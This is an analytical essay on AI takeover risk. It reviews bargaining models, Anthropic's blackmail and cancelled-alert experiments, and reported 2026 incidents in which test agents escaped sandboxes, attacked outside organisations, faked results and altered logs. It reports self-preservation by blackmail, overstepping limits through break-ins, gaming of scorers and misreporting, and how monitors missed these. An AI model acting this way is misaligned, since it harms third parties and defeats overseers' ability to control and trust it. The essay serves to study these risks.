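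Even an AI with no such concern might accept a bargain if it would lose something by going to war. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side could expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than 40%. If the AI's chance of winning were 95%, it would expect 76% from war and people would expect 4%. Both would then prefer a deal that left people with between 4% and 24%.

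If the AI had a 99% chance of winning a war that destroyed only 1% of the resources at stake, people could bargain for at most about 2% of them. That would still be far more than they need to stay alive.

The bargain would be hard to sustain, because an AI that becomes stronger next year can demand better terms, and nobody may be able to hold it to the old ones. People who expect this have a reason to attack while they can still win. Salib and Goldstein's model has a similar problem, because trade could make an AI of moderate power rich enough to become unbeatable. They reply that without rights, such an AI would attack anyway, so at worst trade delays the war. But the delay could remove whatever chance people had of winning.

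### The fear of a rival

An AI that nobody could switch off might still have reason to fear people, because they could build another AI as capable as itself. In Saklakov's model, *p* could include the chance that a rival displaces the first AI, and a higher *p* makes fighting worthwhile even at greater losses. However, the AI could remove this threat without killing everyone, by controlling the factories that make advanced chips or by stopping anyone from training new systems.

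Rival AIs that already exist could make an attack on humanity more or less likely. Saklakov suggests that one AI might move against people to get ahead of another, and conjectures that a single AI with something to gain from fighting could draw all the others into a conflict. But a war with humanity would use up resources that an AI might need against its rivals, and people could be useful allies.

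Salib and Goldstein avoid the problem by treating all AI systems as one player. They think this could be realistic if the first highly capable AI copied itself many times and the copies shared its goals.

### Could an AI kill everyone?

An AI with a motive to destroy humanity may still be unable to do it. In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers examined three scenarios and concluded that AI was unlikely at that time to wipe out humanity on its own. It could still cause great devastation if somebody programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

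RAND scientist Vermeer, writing about the study in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, describes AI doom as a less tangible concern than other global dangers. Killing everyone is much harder than causing a disaster or taking control. AI systems have become far more capable since the study, although its conditions about access and authority still depend partly on what people allow. The conditions also describe an AI that sets out to cause destruction, so they don't cover one that ruins the climate as a by-product of its industry.

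Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI in permanent control would not need to hurry. It could take billions of years to carry out its plans, so the difficulty of killing everyone quickly is little comfort once people have lost power. But an AI that secure would no longer need to fear people. If it killed them then, it would probably be for their resources, or because it didn't care what happened to them, rather than to protect itself.

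## Laboratory scenarios in which a model could let a person die

Nobody can observe how a superintelligence would treat a person who could switch it off, so researchers put a present-day AI model in a fictional workplace, let it find out that somebody is about to replace it, and record what it does. The best-known study of this kind is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025. Agentic misalignment is when an AI agent knowingly acts against the organisation it works for, either to stay in operation or to pursue what it takes to be its goal.

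### An email agent facing replacement

The researchers tested 16 models from several developers. They told each model that it handled email for a company, called Summit Bridge in the first experiments, and let it read the company's messages and send emails. In many runs they also gave the model a harmless goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The company, its staff and the emails were fictional.

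The emails put the model under pressure from a threat of replacement and a conflict of goals. An executive named Kyle Johnson planned to wipe the model at 5 p.m. that day. The company had also changed direction, and the new model would not pursue the old goal. The emails also revealed that Johnson was having an affair.

Under both pressures, leading models usually threatened to expose the affair unless Johnson cancelled the wipe. Willison's blog post *Agentic Misalignment* reproduces Anthropic's chart for five of these models, which blackmailed Johnson in 79% to 96% of runs. According to VentureBeat, either pressure alone was enough to produce harmful behaviour.

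A second scenario tested the effect of conflicting goals alone. A competitor whose aims matched the model's goal asked it for confidential plans. The researchers made clear that refusing would not lead to the model's replacement and that leaking would not help its position. All 16 models leaked documents at least sometimes. In *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2025) gives leak rates of 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 6% for GPT-4o, but 99% or 100% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models.

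In another variation, the replacement was a better model with the same goals, and models still blackmailed Johnson. The theory of instrumental goals doesn't straightforwardly predict this, since an agent that cares only about its goal should welcome a successor that will pursue it better. In one run, Claude Opus 4 wrote that it couldn't verify the company's assurance about the new model's priorities, and that doubt would give it a reason to resist being replaced.

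### The cancelled alert

The researchers then built a deliberately extreme scenario to find out whether there was anything the models would refuse to do. Johnson is trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen. An automatic alert is about to summon the emergency services, but the model can cancel it. Help will come if the model does nothing, so it would have to cancel the alert to let Johnson die.

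The table gives results for six of the models that faced both scenarios. The blackmail figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash comes from VentureBeat, and all the other figures come from Anthropic's charts.

| Model | Blackmailed the executive | Cancelled the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
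| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |

In the server-room scenario, Claude Sonnet 3.6 cancelled the alert in 93% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 22%, GPT-4.5 in 7% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none. The average for all ten models was 59%.

The variation between models matters as much as the average. Sonnet 3.6 and Sonnet 3.7 are successive models from the same company, yet one nearly always let Johnson die and the other never did. Two such similar models should not differ this much if any capable agent would harm people who get in its way. The difference supports Thorstad's view that an AI's behaviour depends heavily on how its developers train it.

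In control runs, where the models faced neither replacement nor a conflict of goals, none of them blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was by Llama 4 Maverick, once in 100 runs. For the server-room scenario, the researchers excluded any model that cancelled the alert more than 1% of the time when it had no reason to want Johnson dead. The remaining models were therefore not cancelling alerts because they misunderstood what the button did.

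The researchers added instructions not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage, which reduced the blackmail rate from 96% to 37% but did not eliminate it. Benjamin Wright, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that this was a failure of training. He added that no person or program monitored what the agent sent in the experiments, and that such monitoring could prevent the harm.

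### When the model thinks it is a test

A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than it would in real use, or might do what the test seems to invite. To investigate this, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real before acting. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real and 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was a test.

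Salib infers that models may behave worse in the world than in the laboratory. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model itself judged whether each run was a test. Something else in its reasoning could have affected both that judgement and its behaviour. For example, examining the emails sceptically might have made it both suspect a test and more hesitant to blackmail.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* on a later experiment in which researchers suppressed the patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent awareness of being in a test. The model's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Suspicion of a test therefore seems to explain some of that model's good behaviour. Unless the suppression was incomplete, such suspicion probably doesn't explain most of the good behaviour, because 7% is still far below the 2025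 rates.

### A scene with one way out

The most obvious objection is that the researchers contrived the choice. Some versions included emails in which colleagues had tried and failed to change Johnson's mind, which left blackmail as the only option likely to work. Anthropic acknowledged this, and said that models preferred ethical means when they had any. A rate of 96% in such a scenario doesn't measure how often a model would face one in real use.

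Salib accepts that many of the models would have tried persuasion first if it had seemed promising, but he doesn't find this very reassuring, because companies replace their models all the time and a model might often have good reason to think that persuasion won't stop them. He also answers the objection that the instructions pushed the models into harmful behavior. An earlier experiment had told models that nothing mattered except their goal, but this one never told them how to rank their goal against other concerns, and in some versions it gave them no goal at all.

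The objection weakens predictions about how models would behave in offices more than it weakens the AI-in-a-box thought experiment, because a boxed AI would also have very few options and one person would decide its fate. Blackmail requires only a message, and a boxed AI can always send one.

Anthropic itself also noted that the emails placed the affair, the deadline and the executive's name close together, so a model might treat them as plot devices that have to be used, like Chekhov's gun. Its behaviour would then reflect what seems to fit the story.

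### Acting out a familiar story

Anthropic's researchers later reached a similar view. Developers first train a language model to predict a huge amount of existing text, which is called *pretraining*, and then train it to behave as a helpful assistant. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the assistant training of the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of conversations, and so didn't cover acting independently with email and other tools. The researchers think that, in those situations, the model treated its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and relied on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining.

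In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. It still misbehaved often when the AI was called Claude, so playing a different character explains only part of the result.

The researchers also trained models on fictional stories about AI systems behaving well. Although the stories weren't about blackmail, a large collection of them, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This shows that stories can change the behaviour, but it doesn't prove that stories caused it in the first place, since good examples might help whatever the cause.

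Training the model on about 10,000 cases in which an AI resisted a very similar temptation reduced misbehaviour surprisingly little, from 22% to 15% averaged over three scenarios. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice.

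### Does writing about dangerous AI make AI dangerous?

If models learn how to behave from stories about AI, frightening stories might make them behave worse. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a small language model from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on about 550 billion tokens of text.

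The first version was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, a filter removed most documents about AI, which amounted to about 9% of the main training text. The third and fourth were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, describing AI systems that behaved badly or well in high-stakes situations. These documents imitated news articles, research papers, science fiction and other kinds of writing.

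The researchers then gave each version 4,174 short scenarios and asked it to choose between two actions. The bad action, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, was always one that would be useful for many goals. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether any effect carried over to situations the documents did not cover.

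| Text the model read | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. Extra documents about misaligned AI raised the rate of bad choices by six percentage points in the situations they covered and had no effect elsewhere. Removing text about AI lowered the rate by more than that, but the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion, so frightening stories alone can't explain this result. A model choosing at random would make the bad choice half the time, so the ordinary model's 45% looks more like a lack of firm preference than a tendency to choose badly.

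All four versions then went through the same assistant training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version pretrained with good examples made the bad choice 9% of the time, and the ordinary version 34%. The version pretrained with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has seen plenty of it. However, bad examples added only late in pretraining caused a lasting increase in bad choices.

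These models were too weak to run an email account or plan blackmail. Tice and colleagues measured which of two answers the models picked in a single reply, and had the resources to train each version only once. The study is good evidence that the text about AI a model is trained on affects what it predicts an AI will do, but much weaker evidence that such text explains how a capable agent acts under pressure.

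### How newer models score

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the 2026 research, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 has blackmailed anyone in the original blackmail test. Among earlier models, Opus 4 had the highest blackmail rate, at 96%.

The first of these perfect scores deserves the least trust, because Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios very similar to the test. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* describes nearly perfect behaviour in scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, but omits the full results because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. Anthropic didn't train later models on these scenarios, and Opus 4.5 and its successors also behaved better than Sonnet 4.5 in situations very different from their training. But the scenarios have been public since June 2025, so newer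 models' training data may include descriptions of them.

A small outside check suggests the same is true of other developers' models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail and espionage scenarios a few times each on newer models from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. None took the harmful action, although some answers hit the length limit before the model had finished refusing. The paper concludes that a real test now needs harder, less widely known scenarios.

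Some of those now exist. Lynch and colleagues, whose lead author also worked on the 2025 study, tested models from six developers in new fictional workplaces, with 20 runs per model:

- In one scenario, an AI research assistant objected to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models never did so, though they often interfered openly.
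- In another, a company founder wanted help hiding a suspicious payment. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 13, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did.
- In a third, an AI discovered that its company was misreporting a safety result. Claude Opus 4.7 sent confidential information outside the company in 3 runs, and no other model did so more than once.

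Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures, because they searched for failures by repeatedly adjusting the scenarios against particular models. Their samples are also small. By their statistical method, a model that never misbehaved in 20 runs could still have a true misbehavior rate of up to about 16%.

None of the three scenarios tests whether a model would let somebody die, so they can't show how today's models would treat Johnson if they believed he was real. Other experiments, including *ShutdownMod* (2026), specifically test resistance to shutdown.

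Anthropic's testing has also become much broader. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports an automated audit of about 4,100 investigations per model. The audit measured, among other things, how readily a model does something seriously harmful after deciding that its situation isn't real. Mythos 5.1 did this much less than Mythos 5 and about as much as Opus 5. In the 2025 study, models behaved better when they believed the scene was fictional. But an agent that wrongly believes this while connected to real systems could do real damage, which became a practical concern in 2026.

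### Calculated or imitated

The models' written reasoning in 2025 often looked like calculation. In one run, GPT-4.5's reasoning compared the danger of acting unethically with the threat to its existence, and the model then wrote the blackmail email. But a model continuing a story about a scheming AI would also write out the AI's thoughts, and Salib notes that it's uncertain how well such text reflects what drives a model's choices. The control conditions don't show whether a model was calculating or continuing a story, because a model doing either would behave well when nobody threatened it. In a story, a machine needs a motive to turn on its maker.

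A sharper test would keep the scene the same and change only what the harmful act achieves. Lynch and colleagues did something like this in a different setting. They asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its instructions. It had always refused, on ethical grounds, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers told the judges how developers would use the labels, and compared two versions:

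| Judge | Wrong labels when the correct one would train future models not to refuse | Wrong labels when the wrong one would do so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74% | 3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 86% | 17% |

The evidence and the correct answer were identical in both versions, so the judges were responding to the consequences. Some wrote that they were changing the label to protect behaviour they thought was right. A stricter definition of compliance brought Mythos Preview's rate down to 7%, mostly because the model declined to give a label. Models from other developers gave far fewer wrong labels, but the researchers had chosen cases that Claude models tend to care about.

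This looks more like acting for a purpose than repeating a familiar plot, although the purpose was to defend a principle, not to survive. Both explanations can be true, since a model could pick up its aims from the text it reads and still be good at choosing means to them. Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals depends only on an agent's ability to choose means, wherever its final goals come from.

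The distinction matters more for prevention. If the behaviour comes mainly from imitation, developers can reduce it by changing the model's training text, as Kutasov and Tice and their colleagues did. If it comes from the model competently pursuing a goal, changing the text will help only if that changes the goal, and a more capable model may find harmful options that no story or test had described.

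## Real models that left their test environments in 2026

In 2026, models under test reached computers belonging to real organisations and broke into several of them, whereas the executive in the server room and the company that planned to replace its AI were fictional. For most of the 2026 cases, we know what task the model had, whether it had reason to know it was crossing a limit, what it did outside the test environment and what harm followed. We also know something about whether it hid anything and what stopped it.

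### A cryptocurrency miner and an email

In March, developers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found that one of their models had connected to an outside server without permission and was trying to mine cryptocurrency. AFP's *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026) reports that the model did this on its own initiative. The developers' technical report adds that the model was in training and that firewall alerts exposed the activity. The mining mainly harmed the developers, by using computing power meant for training. AFP mentions no attempt to hide the mining and doesn't quote the model's reasoning, so it's unclear whether the model had worked out that it was breaking a rule.

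This case looks the most like an AI gathering resources for their own sake. But nobody has reported what the model would have done with the money, and it may only have been repeating a pattern from its training text.

In early April, Sam Bowman, who works on safety at Anthropic, received an email from Claude Mythos Preview saying that it was on the internet. The model was in a test that was supposed to keep it offline. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, its instructions were to try to get out and to message the researcher if it succeeded, a detail missing from AFP's short account. But the model also posted details of its method on several obscure public web pages without being asked.

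### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest of these cases by far began inside OpenAI. In July, hundreds of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data.

The agents were taking a test, ExploitGym, that requires each agent to find a weakness in software and use it to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were not allowed to use the internet and ran with fewer safeguards than the company's public models. Most were copies of an unreleased research model.

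OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded it couldn't solve its task honestly left a message in an internal software store that the others could also access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in the records for 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

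Within four hours, the agents had found a way to produce the hidden code for any task without solving it. But some had read the published description of the test and believed the scorer would also check how they got the code. The most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how agents got the code, so breaking into another company was unnecessary and didn't improve their scores.

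Some of the agents clearly had reason to know they were crossing a limit. One wrote that it was attacking a third party, "potentially outside intended scope", and that this was arguably unauthorised, but that the goal was still to find a solution. Another wrote that they should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. A third then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline.

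The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took a limited amount of private data and accessed the company's messaging platform. They also gained full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

The agents tried to hide their cheating. Greenblatt reports that more than 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked command results, although all the fakes the investigators saw were obvious trial runs. Agents also tried to alter their logs, but the investigators didn't see them succeed in changing the records the transcripts came from. The agents usually aimed to satisfy the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. This is only partly reassuring, because a log altered to satisfy the scorer would also mislead anyone who read it.

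OpenAI had several chances to notice sooner. Agents first used the software store to leave messages during training in May, and one of the company's teams saw some of this activity later that month. The leaders who dealt with a breakdown of the store in early July didn't know about the message board. Engineers unknowingly erased the board when they rebuilt the store, but agents had set up a new one by 8 July. A security alert led OpenAI to the agents on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in. OpenAI then began stopping the test runs and later quarantined the research model.

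OpenAI blames the behaviour partly on *reward hacking* in training, which means earning the reward for a task in a way the developers didn't intend, such as looking up the answer. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training then reinforced this. OpenAI thinks communication between agents also began in training, as an extension of exercises in which they were allowed to work together.

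The difficulty of the test also gave the agents more reason to leave the box. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. These agents mostly had goals they couldn't achieve inside the box.

### Four break-ins that Anthropic found afterwards

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. Anthropic added a fourth in a longer assessment in September.

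All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside company. The model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden code, as in ExploitGym. The prompt told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models didn't have to get through a barrier.

| Model | What it concluded about the target | What it did |
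|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic had not studied this in depth by September | Broke into outside systems after trying and failing to end its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It was a real company, but part of the exercise | Downloaded user data and deleted records, in four runs against a company that shared the fictional target's name |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It was simulated, despite strong evidence that it was real | Published a malicious software package, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |
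| Unreleased research model | It was simulated, and later that it was real | Broke into one company's application, then stopped |

The Mythos 5 case worries Anthropic most. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then reasoned that everything was simulated after all, partly because the computers it reached gave the year as 2026. It tried and failed to get money for one step in registering an account, then found another way. When real computers began to install the package, the model took them for scripted parts of the exercise. The package ran on 15 systems in about an hour before the public registry's security software removed it. One of those systems belonged to the security company, which the model hadn't known existed.

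Nobody stopped any of these attacks. The research model ended its own attack when it identified the target as real, but it usually kept going when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the same run. Anthropic found the first three cases on 24 July, and the two affected organisations it had reached by the end of the month hadn't noticed anything. The fourth case dated from January but came to light only in August.

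Anthropic at first called the three cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the prompt had given the models false information. It largely withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from several points in the record and edited what the model could see. Clearer evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognize that the systems were real when they saw the same evidence without the history of the attack.

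The company now describes two faults, *biased reasoning* (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and *recklessness* (continuing with a task even when this could do harm). It found no attempt to hide evidence, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. It also regrets relying so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. When researchers later questioned Mythos 5, it was more likely to admit that it might have done harm if they told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

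In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, down from about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

There was also a fifth case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions. This counts as an escape under the broad definition, even though the model already had internet access.

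### The research model that reached a chatbot

On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another of its research models got online. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the model was working on an information-search task without permission to use the internet. It found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to a public chatbot. The press accounts describe no break-in or concealment in this case and don't report whether the model considered that it might be breaking a rule.

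OpenAI's monitoring worked much faster than in July. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and the run continued for roughly two and a half hours after the alert, until employees shut it down manually.

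OpenAI had already paused training for two weeks from late July. It now paused the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October, and said it would not resume training the model involved. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises the changes the company had made by November:

- It trains frontier research models without live internet access, and has teams of its own models try to get out of the sandboxes.
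- If a model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically.
- A central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
- A model must pass a safety review before employees can use it, and another before its public release.

OpenAI does not claim that its sandboxes are impossible to breach. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, before continuing it.

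This section does not cover every case. Kahn reports that OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of other incidents, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia. California sued the company in November over at least 80 incidents.

### A box without a gatekeeper

These models got out through gaps in the barriers or connections that someone had left open, not by persuading a gatekeeper to release them. Yudkowsky's rules for the gatekeeper games had excluded such routes as ordinary security lapses. Mythos Preview wrote to the researcher in charge, but only after it had got out.

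Persuasion still played a part. OpenAI found that the agents' messages changed one another's behaviour, and that agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on. Anthropic researchers tested whether a new type of AI monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event and flags dangerous behaviour, would have caught the three cases they had studied in depth. It would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's argument that everything was simulated convinced the monitor too.

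The model at the UK institute may also have targeted people. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), an essay published on the first anniversary of Yudkowsky and Soares's book of the same name, described the case as one of "socially engineering humans", which means manipulating people to get something from them. The model already had internet access, so it did not need to persuade anyone to let it out of a box.

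The thought experiment also usually imagines a single AI. At OpenAI, the barrier between agents failed first, and each agent could then build on what the others had found. Some agents ended their own runs early to gather information about the scorer for the others. This makes sense if the agents care about passing the test and other copies can carry on, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that every agent will try to preserve itself.

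Mythos 5 and the research model treated real systems as simulated and attacked them, reasoning that nobody would be hurt. Some writers hope for the opposite effect, that an AI which suspects it is in a simulation will spare humanity in case somebody is watching and will reward it.

The harm was mostly a side effect. The security company that Mythos 5 broke into was unrelated to the task, and OpenAI's agents targeted Hugging Face only because it might have held information about a test. None of the reports describes an attempt to kill anyone or to do harm for its own sake.

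### What a test score can't predict

None of these models tried to kill anyone, but that is very weak evidence about whether an escaped superintelligence would want to destroy people. Killing someone would not have helped any of the models retrieve a hidden code or answer a search question, and they had no obvious means of doing it.

A superintelligence would also have stronger incentives than OpenAI's agents, which could gain only a better score. If it expected to keep its freedom, it could gain energy, computers and protection from being switched off. It would also have more options. OpenAI could stop its agents by ending their runs because it controlled the computers they ran on. Anthropic reports that Claude did not copy itself elsewhere in the first three of its cases, but a more capable system might do so before anyone noticed.

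Even a 35-second stop might be slow if a mind thought a million times faster than a person, as Vinge imagined. Such a mind could do more than a year of human thinking in 35 seconds, and about 285 years of it in the two and a half hours on 20 September.

The incidents are equally weak evidence that a superintelligence *would* kill people. In the cases at OpenAI in July and at Anthropic, the developers had reduced the safeguards and told the models to attack something. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack and other safeguards are in place. The agents at OpenAI also got in each other's way, ignored requests to pause and spent days on a check that didn't exist, so they were far from a single powerful mind with a plan.

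There is also selection bias, since we only know about the cases that developers, security software or victims found. Anthropic's later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious, which is reassuring about crude attacks in those records. But any search is less likely to find an agent that hides its tracks well, so we can't infer how common concealment is from its absence in the known cases.

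### Reckless, power-seeking or not yet capable

In July, Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, gave AFP a bleaker explanation of the OpenAI case than Anthropic gave of its own cases. Ladish said the models understood that OpenAI did not want them to leave the sandbox, "but they did it anyway". He thought they had got out before they had any plan for using the internet, and that this was almost predictable because freedom helps a system pursue whatever goals it has. This reasoning applies the instrumental convergence thesis to a real case. He also expected the problem to get harder as models became better at hiding what they do.

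OpenAI's later account partly supports Ladish. Agents had obtained internet access by late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. During the attack, some stopped thinking about their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group. But much of this has simpler explanations. Answers to the tasks might have been online, and training had rewarded some agents for probing their surroundings. Most of the tasks on the message board had never been solved by any model, which suggests that agents looked for outside help mainly when they were stuck. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving agents easy tasks and seeing whether they still try to get out.

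Ladish and Anthropic disagree less than they first appear to, because an indifferent agent, though it has no malice, would look reckless to anyone who got in its way. They differ more over what will happen next. If recklessness is a bad habit from training, better training should reduce it, and the fall from 80% to 30% suggests this may already be happening. If it comes from pursuing difficult goals single-mindedly, it may return whenever developers give a more capable model a harder task.

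In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe their view as a middle ground between those of people who work in computer security and people who work on AI safety. They observe that people in AI safety have largely treated the events as an alignment crisis. For Anthropic's cases, the choice of explanation affects how reassuring it is that the models got out through an open connection. Closing the connection would have prevented all four incidents, as the company points out, but it would not have changed how the models reasoned once they were outside.

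In October, METR assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

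The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. If METR is right, the low risk in July is little evidence that later models will also be low-risk, because the case for low risk weakens as models become more capable.
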